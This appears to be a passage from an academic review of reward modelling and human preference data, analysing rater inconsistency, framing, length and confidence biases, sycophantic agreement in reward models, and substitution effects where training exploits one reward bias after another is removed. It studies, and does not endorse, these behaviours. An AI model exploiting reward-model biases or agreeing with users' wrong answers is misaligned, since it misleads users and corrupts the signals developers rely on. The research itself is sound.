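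The experimenter also has to explain the conflict to the subject, and the explanation might influence the revision. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) remarks that such experiments involve some sort of "education" or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck used neutral wording, gave no default, and described conflicts with the reversed rules in the same language. These precautions reduce the risk, but they do not show what the same people would have decided after a different explanation.

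### Checking raters for consistency

Another option is to discard only the verdicts of raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues, whose seven pairs of prompts illustrated the reason-sensitivity test at the start, made the fullest attempt to find such raters in the kind of data developers use. They studied two datasets, PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which people scored how harmful prompts were. Both used scales of about 100 points.

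To find comparable items, Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to convert each prompt into a vector. In PRISM, they counted two prompts as similar if the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 for identical prompts, was at least 0.9. For PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice, they lowered the threshold to 0.7. They called a pair of similar items inconsistent if one person's scores for them differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

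Both counts include cases where raters may have had good reason to give different scores. In 71 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the prompts or the chatbot's responses differed, and a different response may deserve a different score. The problem is clearer in PluriHarms, which expected different ratings for four of the seven pairs. By the figures in its appendix, in 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases the annotator rated the worse prompt as clearly more harmful, as expected. A measure of similarity cannot replace a relevance list, because it does not distinguish a small change of wording that matters from one that doesn't.

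For a stricter check, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 cases in which one person had scored the same response from the same model more than once. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The average gap across the 44 cases was 35 points. However, these cases all come from pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so they do not show how often people contradict themselves on repeated items.

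Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by their likely cause. They attributed 25 to the annotator having no real preference, 14 to a preference made up on the spot, 4 to confusion about the task and 1 to a real but unsettled view. All 18 cases of greetings, thanks and other generic exchanges fell into the first group. This is weak support for the classification, because they sorted cases partly by whether anybody could plausibly have a preference about the content.

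In PluriHarms, one researcher characterised all seven pairs, and the paper recommends independent validation. The three "equivalent" pairs produced these results:

| Subject of the pair | Average harm rating, first and second version | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of a bank's executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
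| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Together these make up the overall figure of 16.7%. The two prompts about the bank ask different questions, one about the degrees its senior executives usually hold and the other about where its chief executive studied. Ghafouri and colleagues call them equivalent because both ask for public information and neither is meaningfully harmful. In doing so they judge that the two prompts deserve the same rating, so this entry in their list presupposes the correct verdict. Few people would dispute that verdict, but the reactor pair is less clear. Its first version describes a more sudden change than the second, and the annotators as a group rated the first 15 points more harmful. They may have been responding to alarming vocabulary, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe, or to a difference in danger.

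The most striking claim in the paper is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The filter does not use repeated items or equivalent pairs. For each annotator and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, it computes

variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of equally many ratings drawn at random from all those she gave.

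An annotator with a low ratio counts as consistent, but some prompts within a theme are much worse than others. Five privacy prompts, for example, might range from harmless to very harmful. An annotator who gives all five a score of 95 has a variance of zero and a perfect ratio. Another who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in the right order, has a variance of 800. If her ratings overall are equally spread out, her ratio is 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as indistinguishable from random grouping. The filter would then remove the second annotator, who responds to reasons, and keep the first, who ignores them.

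This may partly explain why annotators with low ratios gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are systematically more permissive, but some of those annotators may have recognised the milder prompts as mild.

The 18.6% figure is also hard to reconstruct. To compute majorities, PluriHarms repeatedly drew five annotators for each of its 150 prompts. The appendix reports that verdicts changed for 17 prompts when the five came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Seventeen prompts would be about 11%, and only the two counts added together come close to 18.6%.

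Better measures would not remove the main limitation, which Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge: consistency is necessary for a valid rating but not sufficient. In one of their examples, an annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developers meant something else. She will rate repeated items consistently. So will a rater who adds 20 points to every confident answer, because the answer sounds just as confident the second time. Detecting the second rater's bias requires showing her the same answer in two tones, and counting the difference in her scores as an error requires a list that classes tone as a frame.

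### Whether equivalent wordings are equivalent

Ghafouri and colleagues advise people writing such pairs to change the surface wording without adding or removing information. This is harder than it sounds, because readers infer things that a description does not state.

David Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, examines what the usual framing problems leave out. In the disease problem, the description of the certain option states that 200 of the 600 people will be saved but does not mention the other 400. A reader may take this to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and may likewise take "400 people will die" in the other wording to mean at least 400. The gamble saves 200 people on average. For this reader, the certain option is therefore at least as good as the gamble in the first wording and no better in the second, so switching from one to the other would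 be sensible.

In Mandel's experiments, most people read the numbers as minimums, and the framing effect vanished when the options said "exactly". Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) dispute his explanation in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation*, reporting that the effect survived when they removed the ambiguity. So it is still unclear how much of the original effect comes from how readers understood the numbers. A tester can at least ask raters how they understood each version of a prompt. If they understood the two versions differently, a difference in their ratings is not evidence of framing.

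Two descriptions can also be unambiguous and still carry different information. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) point out that a speaker's choice of wording often depends on what she knows. Two descriptions that imply each other are logically equivalent, but they are equivalent in information only if a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. In one experiment, people poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one. When then asked for the "half-empty" cup, they were more likely to pick the one that had started out full.

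Suppose a manager can describe a research team by saying either that 30 of its 50 projects succeeded or that 20 of them failed. She mentions the successes 80% of the time if the team is better than most, and 50% of the time if it is worse. A listener who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the team is better than most should raise that to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%, if he hears about the successes, and lower it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%, if he hears about the failures. He therefore has a good reason to judge the team differently depending on which description he hears, even though the two descriptions imply each other.

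The same argument could apply to a confident tone. If people who know a subject usually sound more confident than people who don't, a rater who cannot check an answer has some reason to trust a confident one. A tester can find out whether this reasoning works for a given set of AI outputs, without consulting anybody's approvals, by checking whether the confident outputs are more often correct. It failed in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, where the tone came from a hidden instruction instead of from knowledge, and the hesitant outputs contained fewer errors. The crowdworkers may have been applying a sensible habit in a setting where it misled them.

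Where tone does predict accuracy, it helps only a rater who doesn't already know whether the answer is correct. Tone may also stop predicting accuracy if developers train chatbots on approvals that reward confidence, because the chatbots could learn to sound sure of everything. Hosking and colleagues found a preliminary sign of this. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose outputs received the same quality scores, though the models also differed in other ways.

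## Experiments on reward models: lists stipulated by designers

Developers who train reward models need a relevance list before raters or philosophers have agreed on one, so they usually stipulate it. Many start by ruling out a single feature, length. In the early work that Yang and colleagues recount, Chen and colleagues (2024) built ODIN, a reward model that scores quality and length separately so that developers can drop the length score. Park and colleagues (2024) added a length penalty to direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on raters' comparisons without a separate reward model. The designers could not have used either method to discover that length was a problem, because they had decided that beforehand.

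### Three ways to enforce an entry

The simplest way is a penalty. Lamparth and colleagues use the form

new score = old score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100,

where a token is a word or part of a word and λ sets the strength. With λ = 4, an answer that is 50 tokens longer needs 2 more points from the reward model to break even. The penalty makes scores independent of length only if the reward model was overpaying for length by exactly this amount. A weaker penalty leaves some of the bias in place, while a stronger one turns brevity into a merit, which is a different entry in the list.

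Designers can also estimate how much a reward model over-rewards length and subtract it. They measure how steeply the score rises with length on a fixed set of answers, called the audit set, then deduct points from every answer in proportion to its length. Suppose each additional 100 tokens goes with 1 more point, of which 0.6 reflects fuller content and 0.4 reflects raters' preference for length. The subtraction removes the whole point. To remove only the 0.4, a designer would have to know how much of the approval for long answers is deserved. Lamparth and colleagues suggest subtracting various fractions of the estimate and checking whether any improves the true quality of the trained model's answers. If none does, the correction is removing something valuable, but this check requires a measure of true quality.

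The third method adds training pairs whose answers differ in one feature. If the feature is a reason, the designer labels one answer as better, and if it is a frame, she labels the pair a tie. These labels correspond to the direction and invariance conditions of the reason-sensitivity test, but here the designer uses them to train a reward model rather than to test a rater.

### Crome: a language model names the reasons

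Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use training pairs in a method called Crome. They divide the features of an answer into causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, which determine its quality, and spurious attributes, which merely go along with raters' preferences. The method has five steps:

1. A language model names the causal attributes for the task.
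2. A language model rewrites existing answers to improve or worsen one of these attributes, changing as little else as possible. The improved version enters the training data as better than the original, and the worsened version as worse.
3. Pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, are set against an unrelated question and labelled as ties.
4. A filter keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.
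5. The new reward model trains on the original preferences and the remaining new pairs.

The training loss for a tie is −½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)], where d is the difference between the two scores and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.81 when they are one point apart and 1.13 when they are two points apart. Training therefore pulls the scores together, whichever is higher.

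A clearer explanation is often longer, so a reward model trained on the rewrites to prefer clearer answers might learn to favour length. Pairing the same two answers with an unrelated question solves this problem. The answers still differ in length, but neither is useful, so labelling them a tie trains the model not to reward length alone. Srivastava and colleagues also tried labelling an answer and its paraphrase as a tie, but they warn that paraphrasing can accidentally change the content.

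Designers also stipulate the tie labels. Two irrelevant answers may well deserve the same score if both are harmless, but irrelevant instructions for making a weapon seem worse than an irrelevant recipe. A reward model could also learn to ignore length in irrelevant answers but still favour longer relevant ones, because the original preferences remain in the training data.

Crome rests on two assumptions about the causal attributes. Under the independence assumption, the true quality of an answer depends only on the question and these attributes, so the assumption is a relevance list stated as an axiom. Under the stability assumption, the link between causal attributes and quality would stay the same if other people labelled the answers or another system wrote them, while the links between spurious attributes and quality might change.

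Stability is an unreliable test of which attributes belong on the list. Keeping whatever influences every group of raters may seem to avoid presupposing the list, but it would let in a confident tone that sways almost everyone and leave out a merit that only some groups appreciate, such as bluntness. Srivastava and colleagues assume stability and do not use it to select the attributes.

"Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics" says that Crome produces its training pairs "without any knowledge of spurious factors". This is true in the sense that nobody has to list those factors, which may be numerous and unknown, and it is an advantage over methods that target only length. But a language model, rather than the designer, now chooses the causal attributes, and that choice also determines which features are left over. If the language model names "thoroughness", the reward model may still favor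 length as a sign of it, and if it omits "tact", no training pair will reward tact. Developers train such language models on human text and often on human approval, so the influences that the list should exclude may already have shaped what the language model treats as a good answer.

A theorem in the paper supports the narrower claim. With ideal rewrites, the error in the learned weights grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes, so leaving them unlisted does little harm. However, the theorem takes the causal attributes as given. It also assumes that changing one of them does not change the spurious attributes, although the paper notes elsewhere that clearer answers tend to be longer.

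### Whether a benchmark can validate a list

Most of the evidence for Crome comes from RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. A reward model's score is the percentage of pairs it ranks correctly. The table gives results for models built on Gemma-2-9B that compare two answers directly. RRM is a rival method that also pairs prompts with answers written for other prompts.

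| Method | Average | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with RRM in six combinations of base model and type of reward model. Crome had the higher average in all six, by 1.1 to 5.5 points, and always did better on safety and reasoning. It did worse on chat in five and on harder chat in three. The ordinary chat scores were already above 90%, which left little room for improvement, but we would also expect this pattern if the list worked best where people agree about the right answer.

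The choice of language model matters too. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model in their main experiments, with Gemma-3-27B, the average fell from 87.8 to 85.2, and the score on harder chat fell from 72.3 to 68.8, which was below RRM's. The two models may have named different attributes or produced rewrites of different quality, but the comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

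A higher score shows that a reward model's preferences match the benchmark's labels more often, and those labels reflect the labellers' own list of which features should count. In RM-Bench, another benchmark, the rejected answer in some pairs has the more attractive length or formatting. A reward model that rewards clear formatting will score lower on these pairs, whether or not formatting should count. Two developers who disagree about tone could each build a benchmark on which their own reward model scores higher than the other's.

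Agreement with an independent benchmark is still some evidence for Crome's list, because the list did not come from the benchmark's labels and could have conflicted with them. The evidence is stronger when the labels come from a check that does not depend on anyone's approval. In one such test, a language model wrote several answers to each school maths problem and a reward model picked one. Crome picked correct answers more often than its rivals did. For more varied prompts, GPT-4 judged the picks. With 32 candidates per prompt, it rated Crome's pick better than RRM's in 45% of cases, RRM's better in 22%, and the rest as ties. GPT-4 applies its own unstated criteria for a good answer, so this result cannot settle a dispute about those criteria.

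Yang and colleagues name neither reasons nor frames. Their method, CausalRM, described earlier, splits a reward model's internal representation into a causal and a non-causal part. Another component must reconstruct the original representation from both parts, which discourages the model from discarding information.

Crome risks presupposition, because somebody has to judge whether the language model has named the right attributes. CausalRM risks readmission, because it relies on raters' choices. Crome's list is also easier to challenge, since a critic can read its attributes and object to one, while CausalRM produces only unnamed numbers.

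### Biases that persist in five reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models to see whether known biases had survived earlier attempts to remove them. Four were at or near the top of a current leaderboard, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa. Fein and colleagues specified what an unbiased model should do for each bias, so their list is unusually easy to inspect.

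The test for length required only that padding should not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. Each maths problem had a correct solution of about 171 words, a wrong one of about 184 and a padded correct one of about 477. An unbiased model should prefer the correct solution equally often with or without padding. DeBERTa chose the unpadded correct solution no more often than chance, but chose the padded one at a high rate. Several newer models penalised padding, even when the alternative was wrong. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

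Fein and colleagues tested hedging by comparing direct answers with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure". Their preferred order, from best to worst, was direct and correct, hedged and correct, hedged and wrong, direct and wrong. This is the conditional list from the two-feature example, in which confidence counts for a correct answer and against a wrong one. All five models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer contained a hedge, accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average.

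To correct a bias, they located it in the model's internal representation h, a long vector of numbers. For length, they took the difference between the average vector for padded correct answers and the average for shorter correct answers, and scaled it to a unit vector p. They then replaced h with h − (p·h)p, which removes the component along p so that the score can't use it. This reduced the length and hedging biases and, in three of the models, the influence of an option's position. Corrections for these biases hardly changed average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2, which was 70.1% before and at least 69.3% after.

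The method failed for agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this error without also reducing support for users who were right or causing some other loss. Designers can easily stipulate that agreement should not count, but the models' signal for agreement overlapped with useful signals.

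They also found that rewards varied with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models, a bias that few designers would have thought to list. The correlations averaged around 0.1, but reached magnitudes between 0.2 and 0.4 for some language models.

### When a length penalty changes something else

A correction that works on its target can still have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five reward models above. They used length penalties of λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each, for a total of 12 runs of 600 steps. At each step the chatbot wrote four answers to a prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average.

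They then gave the trained chatbots trivia questions and asked for a probability that each answer was correct. They also gave the chatbots a multiple-choice test.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of an answer, in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence in trivia answers | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Trivia answers that were correct | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Multiple-choice answers that were correct | 61% | 61% | 62% |

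The length penalty shortened answers as intended, but the chatbot became more overconfident and less accurate on open questions. Training without the penalty changed confidence and trivia accuracy little, so Lamparth and colleagues attribute the damage to the penalty. They use the term reward bias substitution for cases where training can no longer gain by exploiting one feature and exploits another instead. Here, the penalty discourages hedging, and reward models already favour confident answers.

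The loss of accuracy is clearer than the shift towards confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, with 15 points coming from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher stated confidence. Stated confidence also became a less reliable guide to which answers were right. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain because the 95% interval for λ = 8 is wide (29% to 52%), but that interval lies below the one for no penalty (53% to 58%). The experiment used one small chatbot and one reward model, so it shows that substitution can happen but not how common it is.

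### Why a fixed audit set cannot certify success

An audit of the corrected reward model could miss this kind of damage. The audit uses a fixed set of answers, while training leads the chatbot to write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove their result in a simplified setting where the score is a weighted sum of features and the features of the chatbot's answers follow a bell curve. If the reward model paid c points per unit of length and the designer removes that payment, the average of any other feature j changes by

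−c × Cov(length, feature j) / β.

The covariance measures how length and feature j vary together in the chatbot's answers before training, and β sets how strongly training keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. If the chatbot's longer answers tend to be less confident, the covariance of length and confidence is negative, and removing the reward for length makes the chatbot more confident.

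The table applies this formula to four chatbots with c = β = 1. It assumes that true quality depends only on correctness, and that length and confidence are frames.

| Covariance of length with correctness | Covariance of length with confidence | Change in correctness | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | none | Success |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Success with a side effect |
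| +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | Substitution |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | none | Overcorrection |

All four rows have the same reward model, correction and audit set, so any score calculated on the audit set is also the same, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in the set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score can distinguish the four outcomes. RewardBench accuracy is such a score, so Crome's gains on it do not show what would happen to a chatbot trained with Crome.

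Audits can still be useful despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues that compared ten reward models' RewardBench accuracy with the quality of the outputs they led to. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the reward models picked the best of several answers and 0.61 when they were used to train a chatbot. A developer can reasonably use benchmark accuracy to choose a promising reward model, but not to prove that a correction worked.

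Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published correction that estimates the relationship between score and length across all prompts. It reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newer reward models now gave shorter answers higher scores, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation across all prompts was the wrong measure of whether the correction had worked.

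Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none with enough evidence to certify success. True quality fell in at least one setting in five of the works, although the evidence for two of these comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own retests. One of the two is Fein and colleagues' method, which still improved results for four of five reward models. Another 12 works measured the outputs of trained or selected models and reported improvements, but did not report what happened to enough other features. The remaining 13 did not use such outputs to measure the change in true quality. The survey therefore mostly documents missing evidence, and many of these methods may have worked.

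The proposed remedy is to examine what chatbots write after training with the corrected reward model, using at least two different starting chatbots. Developers should report true quality along with changes in features such as length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this information is enough to distinguish the four outcomes, but they take the true quality and the list of spurious features as given.

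The result in the third row of the table counts as substitution because confidence is on the list of frames. A designer who considers confidence a merit would call the same result an overcorrection, or no loss at all if she valued confidence as highly as correctness. Nobody can track every feature, and Lamparth and colleagues accept that their procedure can certify only "no substitution within the measured panel". Automated searches can find more features to track, but someone still has to decide which are frames.

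### Where stipulation is good enough

A stipulated list is at least explicit, so anyone who disagrees with Fein and colleagues' order for hedged answers can say exactly which comparison they would reverse. A designer can also stipulate one narrow entry without claiming to know everything that makes an answer good.

Stipulating the list is adequate when people can identify the better answer without relying on the approvals in dispute. A wrong maths solution should not beat a correct one because it is 300 words longer. A multiple-choice option should not be rated higher because it is listed first, nor a false statement because the user believes it. The list still presupposes correct approvals here, but we have good independent grounds for them. A reward model can also apply the entries to answers that nobody has checked.

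It is hard to know how far to extend such corrections beyond the prompts they were built from. When Fein and colleagues applied their length correction, built from maths problems, to the more varied prompts in RewardBench 2, the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. That would be an improvement if length should count for almost nothing on those prompts, but a longer answer to an open question may be better because it covers more. In a separate test on open-ended prompts, they built a new correction from similar prompts and used the reward models to pick answers. The picks improved for four of the five models, according to a win rate that adjusts for length. Anyone who thinks the longer answers were better because they covered more would object to that adjustment too.

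## Surveys and audits: how features are sorted in practice

Researchers who call a feature spurious are judging that it should not count, and they justify this judgment in different ways. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) surveyed 287 papers to identify these justifications.

They searched the academic database Semantic Scholar for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers with at least one citation and a free PDF. They kept 49 from a random sample of 200, after discarding low-quality preprints and papers on other subjects, such as the "shortcut connections" inside neural networks. Another 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies brought the total to 65. Both authors coded these separately, then compared results and agreed on a set of categories. Applying the categories to the other 513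 search results added 222 relevant papers, and none required a new category.

| Ground for calling a feature spurious | Papers | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|
| It does not hold in new data (generalizability) | 126 | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task (relevance) | 104 | 36% |
| Relying on it does harm (harmfulness) | 80 | 28% |
| A person would not use it (human-likeness) | 53 | 18% |
| It is not a cause of the outcome (causal definition) | 12 | 4% |

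The shares add up to more than 100% because a paper could give several grounds. The causal definition is the standard one in statistics, but hardly any of the papers used it. Bell and Wang call the other four grounds "pragmatic frames", a term unrelated to the frames in the relevance list. The counts show what researchers wrote, which may differ from how they decided. Many papers never define spuriousness and mention a ground only to explain why the problem is worth solving.

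### Where the grounds disagree

Often it makes no difference which ground a researcher picks. Bell and Wang describe a model meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays that had instead learned to rely on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token's position and the rate of pneumonia both varied between hospitals. The token is irrelevant to the disease, relying on it would cause errors at a new hospital, no doctor would use it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt someone.

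The grounds conflict over words such as "gay" and "lesbian" in software that detects toxic comments. These words count under generalizability because online abuse disproportionately targets minorities, so the words predict toxicity in new data as well as old. But they should not count under harmfulness, since software that relies on them will also flag harmless comments in which people mention who they are.

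Even harmfulness, as a criterion, can support opposite choices. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) compared two versions of a correction for a toxicity classifier, one based largely on mentions of identity and the other on insults. For each of eight groups, the identity version was more accurate on harmless comments about the group and less accurate on toxic ones. Choosing between the versions requires deciding whether it is worse to flag a harmless comment or to miss a toxic one.

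We can apply the same grounds to approval. Suppose a confident tone makes nearly everyone more likely to approve of an answer, but confident answers are correct no more often than other answers.

| Ground | What it implies about a confident tone |
|---|---|
| Causal definition | Counts, because changing the tone changes approval |
| Generalizability | Counts, because it also predicts the approval of new raters |
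| Human-likeness | Counts, because people do use it to judge answers |
| Relevance | Is a frame, if the task is to answer correctly |
| Harmfulness | Is a frame, if users come to trust wrong answers |

Tone passes on causal and generalizability grounds because the outcome here is approval. If the outcome were the true quality of the answer, tone might fail on both, but applying these grounds would then presuppose a view of what true quality is.

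Generalizability is the most popular ground and looks the most objective because anyone can test a model on new data, but the result depends on which data they choose. In a standard example, a model learns to tell cows from camels by whether the background is grass or sand. It is right 95% of the time if 95% of the animals in the test photographs stand in their usual surroundings, and 50% of the time if only half of them do. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation holds in every possible set of data, so requiring complete generality would make every feature spurious. Researchers instead ask for features that hold under "natural" shifts or in "real-world" conditions, but they seldom specify which shifts or conditions they mean. Photographs from another city and photographs from another continent could both qualify, and the same feature might hold in one set and fail in the other.

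Bell and Wang cite a proposal to let parties with different interests, including developers and intended users, each define their own test data. A feature that passed all of these tests would have broader support than one that passed only the developer's own test. But as with Crome's stability assumption, a confident tone could still pass all the tests if every party measured approval.

### Finding features without a list

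Designers can only rule on features they have thought of, and an audit can find others. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for the features that predict people's choices in seven datasets without naming any beforehand. Their main tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a limited set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method works as follows:

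1. An embedding model converts each of two competing answers into a vector, and the method subtracts one vector from the other.
2. The autoencoder describes this difference with 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. The sign of a feature shows which answer has more of it.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". A second language model labels 300 other pairs using that description, and the method drops any feature whose labels do not match its values.
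4. A regression estimates how each feature is related to people's choices.

With σ as the function that turns a number into a probability, the regression is

P(first answer wins) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ),

where z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice at equal length. On average, the features gave about two thirds of the improvement over chance that a full reward model achieved.

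Researchers still make some decisions before any features are discovered. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, partly because the vectors are unlikely to capture correctness. Accuracy, which almost everyone would put on a relevance list, therefore had little chance of appearing among the features. The choice of method also affects which features are found. They compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model proposes principles after reading the pairs. On one dataset, the autoencoder revealed a preference for unsafe answers, but none of the ten leading principles from Inverse Constitutional AI covered it.

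That dataset comes from Arena, a public website where people ask two chatbots the same question and vote for the better answer. The table compares some of its features with those from three other datasets. HH-RLHF contains paid annotators' choices between chatbot answers, and in the Reddit data, upvotes on comments count as approval.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in points |
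|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Each figure compares pairs in which the first answer has more of the feature with pairs in which the second does. A change of −31 means the answer that refused won about 35% of the time and the other answer about 65%. These are correlations, and Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure the features caused the votes.

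### Who decided that the votes were wrong

Arena voters disliked refusals, while HH-RLHF annotators preferred them for violent or illegal requests. Movva and colleagues read Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strong, and found that the refusal was usually justified and that the other answer often contained unsafe material. They call the votes against such refusals "misaligned".

They then reversed up to 1,000 of these votes, starting with the pairs where the feature was strongest, and trained a reward model on the result. They tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where random guessing is right 25% of the time. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the right answer 8.9% of the time, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. With 1,000 votes reversed, it was right 46.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the rest of the benchmark did not change significantly.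 Reversing votes also changed Arena's ranking of chatbots. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points on its rating scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112, overtaking Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The researchers used an autoencoder to find the feature and a regression to measure it, but they decided for themselves that the votes were wrong. Somebody who thought chatbots refuse too much could use the same method to find HH-RLHF's choices in favour of refusals and reverse those. The improvement on RewardBench 2 does not show that the votes were wrong, because building that benchmark also required deciding which answers were safe.

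Most people would probably agree with Movva and colleagues' decision when the request is for help with a violent crime. The decision is harder to defend when it covers every kind of refusal, because Arena's voters also marked down answers that avoided sexual roleplay, and people disagree about whether a chatbot should provide it to adults who ask.

Both sides in this dispute could put refusal in R, the set of reason-relevant features, rather than call it a frame, because whether a chatbot helps is a substantive feature of its answer. They disagree about whether refusal counts for or against an answer. A sensible list would make that depend on the request, so that refusal counts in favour of an answer to a would-be poisoner and against an answer to someone who wants a recipe.

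Movva and colleagues also suggest a third category, for features that each user may decide for themselves. In the Community Alignment dataset, which records who made each choice, they measured how much the effect of each feature varied between annotators. The effect of using paragraphs or bulleted lists varied by far the most. Most annotators preferred lists, but the model estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning each annotator's preference on this one feature improved predictions slightly. People also differ over political content, but Movva and colleagues would be more reluctant to personalise that because it could create echo chambers. They based this distinction on their judgement of the risks, since the data show disagreement in both cases.

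The final check on the method also kept discovering features separate from sorting them. Movva and colleagues asked three outside researchers whether each of 47 features that predicted people's choices was clear and useful for understanding what people prefer, but not whether people should prefer it. By the median rating, all 47 were clear and 41 were useful.

### An apology in a safety benchmark

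Ravuru and Srivastava's method, UNMASK, produces features that a computer can check exactly. GPT-4o reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes patterns. Each pattern is a line of code that returns true or false, for example by testing whether an answer has more than 300 words. The method keeps the patterns that predict the label in two separate parts of the data. For ordinary classifiers, it then edits a pattern out of the text and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

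Ravuru and Srivastava define a spurious correlation as any case where an attribute changes the probability of a label. By that formula alone, correctness would be spurious in any benchmark where correct answers are preferred. They sort the features through their instructions to GPT-4o, which define the task and ask for patterns not essential to performing it correctly. GPT-4o therefore writes the first draft of the list from a description of the task.

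The draft can wrongly include words that ought to count. For film reviews, GPT-4o proposed words such as "terrible" and "superb", which plainly bear on whether a review is positive. When Ravuru and Srivastava edited these words out but kept the review's sentiment, the predictions of BERT, an older language model, hardly changed. They had expected this, and explain that sentiment words are "what the task measures". For toxic comments, GPT-4o proposed derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Editing out these words and other listed patterns in the same comment reduced BERT's estimate that the comment was toxic by 67 percentage points, and the words stayed on the list. Yet insults are surely part of what a toxicity task measures. The editing test shows whether a classifier depends on particular words, but those may include words that ought to count.

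Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench 2 for patterns that predict the preferred answer. They found the strongest result in its safety questions, where what they describe as apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. This means the odds of being preferred were 161 times as high for answers with the pattern as for answers without it. If a quarter of the answers without the pattern were preferred, about 98% of those with it would be.

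The detailed results show that this pattern has two parts: the prompt involves personal information, and the answer contains a refusal phrase. Apologetic words on their own have an odds ratio of 25.5, and negative words such as "cannot" have one of 10.2. (The 161 is probably imprecise. Virtually every answer that matched the pattern was the preferred one, so the ratio depends on a handful of exceptions at most.)

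The numbers give some support to reading the phrase as a sign of refusal rather than a shortcut. A safety benchmark is meant to reward behaviour such as refusing to reveal personal information, and the pattern that takes the request into account predicts the preferred answer far better than an apology does. But a reward model trained on similar data could still learn the phrase instead of the refusal, since the two nearly always occur together.

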